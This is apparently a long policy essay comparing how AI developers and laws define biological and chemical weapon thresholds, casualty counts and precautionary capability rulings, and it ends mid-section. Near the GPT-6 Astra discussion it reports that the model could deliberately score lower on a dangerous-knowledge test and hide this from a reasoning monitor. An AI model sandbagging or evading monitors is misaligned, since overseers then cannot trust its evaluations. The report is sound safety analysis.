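| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Who gets the help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
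| Task | Creating or obtaining weapons and deploying them | The whole process of developing and deploying a novel weapon |
| Harm | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic (2026) explained on its page of policy updates that the change would "better track the threat model of concern". The idea seems to be that the main obstacle to developing a novel weapon is a shortage of people who know how, so the danger comes when a model can do what those people do. A model that saves a team time on reading and routine analysis gives it significant help in the ordinary sense, but doesn't remove that obstacle.

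The new wording is clearer because testers can recruit leading specialists and check whether a model performs as well as they do, which isn't possible with "significantly". It still leaves room for judgment, since "functionally" could mean that the model does everything a specialist does or only the parts that a team most needs.

Critics worry that Anthropic raised its threshold as its models approached it. The new wording does look stricter about how much help a model must give. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success alone, 3% with a model and 20% with a specialist. The model triples the team's chance, which most people would call significant help, but it is a poor substitute for the specialist. It would have met the old wording's requirement for the amount of help, but not the new one's.

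Other parts of the threshold became easier to meet. A catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough, whereas the old version required one far beyond that. The team in the new version is also better funded, so it may need less help from the model. A model could therefore, in principle, cross the new threshold without having crossed the old one. Still, Anthropic's verdicts seem to have depended mostly on the amount of help.

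In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold. It argued that its past reasons for finding that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. That may well be true, but it would be true even if the change had raised the threshold. The argument therefore doesn't address the critics' concern that a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

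The system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is the best evidence that such a case could arise. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the phrase it had removed a few weeks earlier. This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which also required harm far beyond COVID-19, because Anthropic's sentence gives no scale of harm. But a reader who had only the old wording would find it hard to explain why the model was below the threshold.

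The treatment of speed has changed too. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that a model might cross the CBRN-4 threshold through "a substantial acceleration in existing processes", without replacing anyone. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. Under the 2025 definition, that uncertainty would have been directly relevant to whether the model had crossed the threshold, at least for state programs. Under the May 2026 definition, faster work counts only if it amounts to replacing a specialist.

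Opus 4.8 was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new wording. Anthropic tested its biological abilities only with automated tests, not trials with people, because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Skipping the trials was reasonable if the earlier verdict was sound. But Anthropic had reached that verdict under the old wording, so nobody had yet tested in a human trial whether a Claude model could stand in for a specialist on a whole project.

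There is still a good case for the rewrite. A company can't use a threshold that many models already meet to decide when to do something new. Without the rewrite, Anthropic would have had to either declare a long list of models dangerous in this special sense or keep ignoring its own wording. Its motive to avoid crossing CB-2 may also be weaker than critics suppose. Under its plan, crossing the threshold would mean extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and advising policymakers about the most worrying threats. It lists the much tighter security it associates with CB-2 only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

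The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026) that Anthropic's definitions had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones, under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". That heading describes the situation before May well. Anthropic took the old CB-2 seriously but never applied it literally, so outsiders could learn little from its wording about where the threshold was.

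SaferAI had warned of this kind of problem before the rewrite. Its assessment found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies publish what they changed and why. Anthropic does better than most here, since it publishes a change log and marked-up copies of its policy, so anyone can compare the two versions of CB-2. Anthropic could also have settled whether the bar had moved by judging its next few models under both wordings and publishing both verdicts.

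Version 3.4 left both biological thresholds unchanged, so CB-1 still depends on "significantly help", the phrase that Anthropic had found unworkable in CB-2. The wording has little practical effect for now because Anthropic already gives its leading models the safeguards that CB-1 calls for. It would matter again if Anthropic wanted to release a model without those safeguards.

In the same document, Anthropic puts a number on a term of degree. Its threshold for AI that automates AI research depends on a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which it defines as double the earlier rate. Even with a number, the definition needed another revision in July, because people had asked whether it would count if progress stayed level but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

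## How many deaths or injuries make a "mass casualty" or "catastrophic" event?

Terms for severe harm vary in meaning even more than terms for assistance. Under California law, a risk can be "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure as few as 51 people. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, covers events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed more than seven million people by official counts, over 100,000 times California's minimum.

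### What emergency doctors mean by "mass casualty"

In emergency medicine, a mass-casualty incident is one that produces more patients at once than local services can manage in their usual way. There is no fixed number of patients, and nobody has to die. A bus crash with 20 injured passengers could overwhelm a small rural hospital, while a big city might spread the same 20 patients over several hospitals and treat them as usual.

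This definition works well for a hospital deciding whether to call in extra staff, but not as a threshold for an AI model, because people can use the model anywhere and the same attack could be a mass-casualty incident in one town but not in another. People who warn about AI and "mass-casualty weapons" almost certainly mean something bigger than a bus crash, but they rarely say how much bigger.

### The numbers in laws, company policies and campaigns

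The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model must also give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

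Both states began with a higher minimum. A draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analyzed in 2025 set it at more than 100 people, and the *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives New York's original minimum as 100 or more. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026. It brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislative findings at the start of SB 53 don't explain why the minimum is 50.

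An earlier California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties" but set no minimum number of casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. If it had become law, a court might have had to decide how many casualties were enough. The bill did set a damage threshold of $500 million, but only for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. A weapon that made a city center unusable but injured few people would have counted only under a catch-all clause for "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

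The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no minimum number of victims either. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists CBRN attacks and accidents among the risks that signatories must assess.

Among the companies, OpenAI has the highest explicit threshold. Its Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of "thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. xAI's 2025 framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind writes of harm "at severe scale" without saying how large that is.

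Campaigners have used both lower and higher standards than any of these. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the vetoed bill, lists using AI to create a CBRN weapon as an extreme risk and doesn't mention casualties. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement in 2023 about the risk of human extinction.

| Text | Minimum number of people | Do injuries count? | Money alternative | Must one incident cause the harm? |
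|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | More than 50 | Yes, if "serious" | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 50 | Yes, if "serious" | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | "Mass casualties", no number | Presumably | None for weapons | Not stated |
| EU code of practice | None | No minimum to count towards | None | No |
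| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Thousands" | Yes, if "grave" | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 | Not mentioned | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| xAI, 2025 framework | More than 100 | No | Over $1 billion | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", no number | Not stated | None | Not stated |
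| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Catastrophic damages", no number | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | No number, but "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Campaign page for SB 1047 | None | No victims needed | None for weapons | Not stated |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 statement | Everyone | No | None | No |

### What the numbers leave open

Even SB 53 leaves room for argument about whether deaths and serious injuries are added together. If an attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 25, the natural reading is that it has harmed 55 people and meets the minimum. But a lawyer could argue that the law requires either 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also don't explain what makes an injury serious. A broken leg probably qualifies, but three days of severe food poisoning might not.

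The single-incident rule can exclude a great deal of harm. If someone poisons 20 people in each of three towns over a month, 60 people are hurt in what could be counted as one incident or three. The rule matters even more for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that a publicly available advanced model could add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. Almost three-quarters of that comes from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing, and they note that most of these would never come close to a catastrophe individually. Total harm can therefore be very large without any single incident reaching California's minimum.

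SB 53's alternative monetary threshold is $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which would normally include lost wages and closed businesses. A pandemic destroys very little property, so a mild one that shut down travel and trade for months could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching SB 53's.

A large enough harm does not by itself meet SB 53's definition. SB 53 excludes information from a model if people can find it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind today's chatbots. An attack with 500 victims might fall outside the definition if the chatbot gave the attacker only what a textbook would have provided. In effect, SB 53 uses a baseline without modern AI, as Google DeepMind does. SB 1047's similar exclusion applied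 to information available from anything other than the large models the bill covered, so another company's smaller chatbot could have counted as an alternative source.

### One company, two meanings of "catastrophic"

Anthropic's policy and California's SB 53 use "catastrophic risk" for harms of very different scale. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses the phrase "in its plain meaning" and not as any statute defines it, and gives the examples of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Under SB 53, catastrophic risks begin at 51 serious injuries, and Anthropic addresses that definition in separate compliance documents.

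The two definitions could also cause trouble outside the documents. SB 53 bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If an Anthropic executive said a model posed almost no catastrophic risk, the statement could be true under the policy's definition but false under the law's. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the footnote would help show good faith, but a listener who knew only one definition could still be misled.

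Anthropic's CB-2 threshold fits the footnote, because a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 could destabilize the world. CB-1 fits less well, because it covers known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and many known chemical weapons could kill hundreds of people without threatening any global system. If "catastrophic" had the footnote's meaning in CB-1, the threshold would cover few chemical weapons, which seems unlikely to be what Anthropic intends. The word probably means something less extreme there, but Anthropic hasn't given a number for it.

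OpenAI also uses two different thresholds. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its duties under SB 53, sets a minimum of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework start at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Both documents use the phrase "severe harm", but an attack that killed 200 people would qualify only under the Frontier Governance Framework. A reader who finds the phrase in an OpenAI announcement therefore has to work out which document OpenAI is applying.

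### Deaths or casualties?

OpenAI's figure of 50 fatalities leaves out the serious injuries that SB 53 counts. This may not change OpenAI's legal duties, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and promises elsewhere in the document to manage catastrophic risks as the law defines them. But an employee who used only the figure would exclude an attack that killed 10 people and left 500 in intensive care.

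Anterola and colleagues make the same mistake in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Early in the paper they correctly describe the statutory trigger as the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, but in the section on biology they give it as "more than 50 deaths arising from a single incident". The mistake doesn't affect their results, because they don't quantify the harm from a biological attack. But anyone who used their method to do so would be comparing a number of casualties with a minimum stated in deaths.

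The mistake is common. The California State Assembly (2025) described the draft of SB 53 in July as covering risks that would result in "more than 100 deaths", though the draft also counted serious injuries. The news site CalMatters (2025) described the final law as covering AI that can kill more than 50 people through a cyberattack or "hurt people" with a CBRN weapon, which implies no minimum number of casualties for weapons. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, mentioned serious injuries but not deaths. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* included both, so advocates aren't always less precise about the threshold than others.

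A summary of SB 1047 on Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, mistakenly said that the bill's alternative threshold, $500 million in damage, applied to weapons as well as cyberattacks. Under that reading, a weapon that damaged only property could have counted as a critical harm even without the catch-all clause.

Many people use "casualties" to mean deaths. Someone who hears that an attack caused 1,000 casualties may think 1,000 people died, even if 990 of the victims recovered. No standard ratio can convert casualties into deaths, because the proportion of victims who die depends on the weapon, the dose and the medical care.

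### Four past events

The four events below can show how much harm each definition requires, though none of them involved AI. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in local restaurants with salmonella to keep voters away from an election. Investigators counted 751 people who fell ill. Forty-five went to hospital, and nobody died.

In 1995, Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, or 14 counting a woman who died of her injuries 25 years later. Hospitals saw about 5,500 people. Doctors classed 17 as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill. Many of the others had mild symptoms or none.

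The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The official count of deaths from COVID-19 is more than seven million, and estimates that include unreported deaths are much higher. COVID-19 is included here only to show scale, which doesn't depend on how the pandemic began.

| Event | Deaths | Injured or ill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured (SB 53, RAISE Act) | More than 50 deaths | Thousands killed or gravely injured (OpenAI) | Comparable to COVID-19 (CB-2) |
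|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | 0 | 751 | Depends on "serious" | No | No | No |
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | 13 or 14 | About 1,040 moderately ill or worse | Yes, narrowly | No | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 17 | No | No | No | No |
| COVID-19 | More than 7 million | Hundreds of millions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the Oregon poisonings would meet SB 53's threshold depends partly on what "serious" means. If an illness is serious only when the patient goes to hospital, there were 45 serious cases, six short of the 51 required. If a few days of severe illness at home is enough, the total could be several hundred. The poisoners also struck several restaurants over a period of weeks, so a lawyer might dispute whether this was a single incident. Everyone survived, but the attack still qualifies as a mass-casualty event under the definition in Amazon's study,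 because it caused more than seven times the minimum of 100 casualties.

The Tokyo attack passes California's minimum because of the number of people injured. The critical and severe cases total 54, just over the minimum. If only the 17 critical cases counted as serious, adding all 14 deaths would give at most 31 people, well below it. If only deaths counted, the attack would not be catastrophic under SB 53 or xAI's framework. Most emergency doctors would still call it a mass-casualty incident, since a single hospital received about 640 patients that day.

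The anthrax letters killed and injured too few people to meet any of the thresholds in the table. They might still meet SB 53's monetary threshold, because estimates of their cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion. Much of that was spent on decontaminating buildings, and it isn't obvious whether this counts as "damage to, or loss of, property". The sender also posted the letters in two batches three weeks apart, so it is again unclear whether they count as a single incident.

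Outsiders can't tell whether the three attacks would count under Google DeepMind's "severe scale" or Anthropic's CB-1, though COVID-19 would surely count under both. The companies presumably have some idea of what would count, since they need one to plan their tests.

COVID-19 killed about half a million times as many people as the Tokyo attack, and few biological attacks or accidents fall between the two. No confirmed biological attack since the Second World War has killed even 50 people. The nearest case was an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. That death toll would meet California's minimum and the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but not xAI's or the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The claim that AI could help novices kill thousands of people could be true, but past cases can't support it because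 such an attack has no modern precedent, with or without AI.

### Why a law and a warning need different numbers

A low threshold suits SB 53 because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess their models, and send regulators summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to CalMatters, fines can reach $1 million per violation. The Assembly's July analysis described the draft as requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. Companies would produce some unnecessary documentation if the threshold were too low, but regulators might not hear about a danger until it had become very large if the threshold were too high. Smaller incidents are also likely to be more common, so regulators can learn more from them.

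Some of the law's reporting duties have an even lower threshold. A developer must report within 15 days if the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model causes any "death or bodily injury", even to one person. But if a chatbot gave expert-level help with an attack that seriously injured 40 people, the harm would seem to fall below the definition of a catastrophic risk, and the developer might not have to report it. An incident-reporting law would be more useful if it covered that case, whatever casualty threshold it set for safety frameworks.

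A high threshold suits claims that AI threatens civilization, because those claims usually support much more drastic measures. Someone who wants governments to halt AI development needs to show a danger that outweighs the medical research and other benefits a halt would delay. Fifty serious injuries wouldn't be enough, since road accidents kill about 100 people a day in the United States alone. OpenAI gives a related reason for its high threshold, which is to ensure that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

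People may cite an assessment based on a low threshold as evidence of a much larger risk. A company that assesses "catastrophic risk" to comply with SB 53 may only be considering attacks the size of the one in Tokyo, but a campaigner could quote its assessment as an admission that AI might destroy society. Conversely, if a company says it has found no catastrophic risk but is only referring to events on the scale of COVID-19, people may think it has ruled out an attack with 500 deaths.

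Any cutoff also ignores how likely the harm is. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds once every ten years and seriously injures 40 people, while another succeeds once every 10,000 years and kills 10,000. The expected harm is four people a year from the common attack and one a year from the rare one, but only the rare one meets SB 53's minimum. Counting expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues propose, would account for likelihood. Very large events may still deserve extra weight, because they can overwhelm hospitals and governments and so cause further deaths that a count of the first victims would miss.

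A severity cutoff is also hard to use in testing a model, because the number of victims depends on the weather, the speed of the medical response and luck as well as the attacker's skill. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin was impure, and a purer batch could have killed many more people in the same trains. Testers can estimate whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but showing that the weapon would injure 60 people rather than 40 would be much harder.

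## What does a company assert when it cannot rule a capability out?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly announced that new models would have the safeguards meant for models that can help novices make biological weapons, but said they weren't sure the new models could do this. People can take such an announcement to mean that the model has the capability, that it probably does, that the company can't rule it out, or only that the company is applying the safeguards anyway.

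"The model has the capability" and "the model probably has it" describe the model. "We can't rule it out" describes only the company's evidence. "We are applying the safeguards" describes what the company has done, and could be true even if the model had no ability in biology. When a company treats a model as past a threshold because it can't show that the model is below it, it is making a precautionary classification.

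### The rulings of 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI was thus saying that the models could not yet do this but soon would. In June, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold soon.

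In May, Anthropic had already given Claude Opus 4 its stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The company called the step precautionary and provisional.

In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it decided to "treat this launch as High capability". In August, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

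A company can lack definitive evidence of a capability and still be able to rule it out, just as anyone can rule out that a pocket calculator helps people make weapons. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence, but only by adding that it had chosen a precautionary approach did it convey that it could not rule the capability out either.

In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's information was accurate and sometimes usable, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. This is a claim about the model, and a stronger one than "we have no definitive evidence". The finding doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than GPT-5, because the two companies use different thresholds. Google DeepMind's requires additional harm "at severe scale" and OpenAI's requires meaningful help to novices, so a model could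 meet one without meeting the other.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A company can have good reason to apply safeguards to a model that is probably harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that it sees a 10% chance that its model can give dangerous help. Applying safeguards to a harmless model needlessly obstructs legitimate researchers, causing 1 unit of harm. Leaving them off a dangerous model causes 99 units. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with safeguards and 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 without them, so the company should apply them.

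In general, if p is the chance that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, safeguards are worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

With these figures, the cutoff is 1 / 100, or 1%. An outsider who knew the costs and saw the company apply safeguards could conclude only that it put the chance above 1%.

A precautionary classification is therefore weak evidence that a model has the capability. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have it. A cautious company might classify all 30 as dangerous, along with 42 of the other 70 because it can't rule the capability out in them. A model classified as dangerous would then have a 30 in 72 chance of having the capability, or about 42%, up from 30% before the announcement. A more cautious company would classify more of the 70 as dangerous, which would make its classification even weaker evidence.

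The calculation is too simple, partly because false alarms affect every biologist who uses the model, and the total harm can be large. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but with stricter filters for the general public. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the filters conservatively, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If nearly all the removed blocks were false alarms, most of the original blocks had fallen on harmless work.

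Anthropic still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. It argues that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that useful research can look dangerous. Its example of the second problem is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably smaller too, but the claim "we apply the safeguards anyway" was only partly true for nearly a year.

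### Did "treated as CB-1" become "has CB-1 capabilities"?

The wording became stronger once, in a summary. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities", and in July it used almost the same words for Claude Opus 5. On September 1, in the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Someone who read only the summaries would think Anthropic had found proof of these capabilities over the summer.

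The rest of the September card doesn't support that reading. Anthropic wrote there that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and concluded from its tests that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it.

Anthropic also had little new evidence. It used three automated tests for CB-1, all of which it had used before. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, between Opus 5 (0.55) and Mythos 5 (0.59). On the remaining test, which Anthropic plans to retire, it scored well below even the "low concern" mark. A trial comparing novices with and without the model could have justified the stronger verb, but Anthropic reported none.

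Anthropic's main argument was that Mythos 5.1 is more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a good reason to keep the safeguards, because if a weaker model might be dangerous, a stronger one might be too, but it doesn't show that any of these models is dangerous. As models become more capable, it becomes more likely that the newest one has CB-1 capabilities, but we can't use this argument to tell when one does.

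In later summaries, Anthropic went back to the weaker verb, "treat". On its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarizes its system cards, Anthropic (2026) writes that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities or meeting the threshold. In the entry for Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter filters, the company writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether "any model" passes. The September summary was therefore more likely worded loosely than meant to change Anthropic's position.

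More than a year after the "provisional" step with Opus 4, Anthropic still hadn't settled whether its models pass the threshold. It has little reason to, because once the safeguards are in place, as it explained in the Opus 5 card, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential". That is true for a company deciding whether to use filters, but legislators and researchers who want to know what novices can do with AI still need the answer. The label now also applies to Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, which the company evaluated only with automated tests. Because small and large models share the label, readers can learn little from it about any one of them.

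### OpenAI's ruling on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the Mythos 5.1 card, is similarly inconsistent. OpenAI states that it has determined that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but elsewhere concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that laboratory trials may change this conclusion.

OpenAI based the ruling mainly on four written tests, with marks derived from experts' scores. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated Astra's scores with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

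| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the mark. But on the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and passed only because OpenAI also counted 16 refusals as correct. Building this precaution into the score makes sense if the model refused questions it could have answered, but nobody knows how many of the 16 it would have got right. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and the one on unpublished protocols, because models may now score too high for either to be informative.

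The virology result is the firmest, since Astra passed easily under either method. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, excluded refusals when it tested a pre-release version and got 57.8%. But OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, and no written test measures those directly, so OpenAI's hedge about laboratory trials is more accurate than the word "reaches".

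A company can later replace "cannot rule out" with a definite conclusion, as OpenAI did for cyberattacks. In August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and by September it had concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. During one test, the model found and used previously unknown flaws in real software, which is close to what the threshold describes. Testers can report such flaws to the software's makers, but they can't ethically let a novice build a biological weapon to see whether it works. Companies are therefore likely to keep saying "cannot rule out" about biological weapons for much longer.

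OpenAI also decided that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology, because it fell short on all four of the new tests for that level. But OpenAI describes its tests as giving a "lower bound on potential capabilities", so a low score can't prove that an ability is absent. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge when told to. When testers also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. This makes low scores less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests.

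The table lists the rulings on help with known weapons.

| Date | Model | Company's wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep research, OpenAI | "On the cusp" | Lacks the capability, but a later model will soon have it |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | Unable to rule out | Not shown to lack it; safeguards applied |
| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI | No "definitive evidence" | Not shown to have it; safeguards applied |
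| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind | Threshold not reached | Lacks it |
| June and July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic | "We treat the model as having" it | Safeguards applied |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | "Has" in the summary, "may cross" in the body | Two different claims |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | "Reaches" and "precautionarily treated as" | Two different claims |
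| September and October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic | "We treat" | Safeguards applied |

### Could the tests have shown a crossing?

By contrast, Anthropic ruled that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. These rulings are only as reliable as the tests' ability to detect a crossing, which outside reviewers question even though they agree with the verdicts.

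Anthropic's two automated tests for CB-2 could not by themselves have shown that a model had crossed the threshold. In one, the model predicts the properties of RNA sequences and designs new ones. In the other, it predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 passed a benchmark of notable capability on each, but Anthropic calls these abilities "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

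The verdict therefore depended mostly on a few experts' judgment. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, but Anthropic did not say how many 4s would have changed the verdict.

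One exercise came close to testing what CB-2 describes. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one specialist team on every measure. These results suggest that the model substituted for scarce expertise.

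Anthropic had reasons not to read it that way. The specialists scored slightly higher overall and noticed technical problems that the model missed, and the task was to write a plan. But all the teams used the model, and Anthropic described the specialists by their field, not as world leaders in it, so even a clear win for the general teams would not have shown that the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

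Reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 ruling also objected that the model may have had too small a budget on the RNA test. Anthropic allowed it one million tokens, worth about $50, and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had resources worth 2 to 10 times as much. They also noted that outsiders had tested the model's ability to do AI research, but that Anthropic reported no outside check of its biological ruling. Anterola and colleagues similarly complain that companies across the industry often rely on private tests that third parties can't easily verify. Anthropic itself was slightly less confident in its ruling because its experts had mostly used an earlier version of the model, which it suspected had more pronounced weaknesses.

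Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but asked what higher number would have crossed it. In the system card passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimate nearly doubled but the feasibility scores are still low, so the verdict depends on which measure matters more. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

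If most of the experts had given Mythos 5.1 a 4 and found no serious mistakes, Anthropic would have struggled to defend its verdict, so it is too strong to say that the expert reviews could not have shown a crossing. The fairer criticism is that Anthropic didn't specify in advance what result would count as a crossing, so outsiders can't tell how close either model came.

Anthropic has reduced the harm a mistake could do by giving Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, though it has not ruled that Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2. An outside review would help reduce the remaining risk. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request such a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

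## What happens to the wording in summaries, headlines and testimony?

Most people never read a system card. They hear about AI and biological weapons from a summary, a news story or a politician, after someone has shortened the original claim. In the cases below, the shortened version often left out the speaker's doubt or a detail about who was getting the help.

### From a threshold to its summary

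A company can change a claim within a single document. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines the CB-1 threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The summary at the front of the card describes a CB-1 model as one that "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon".

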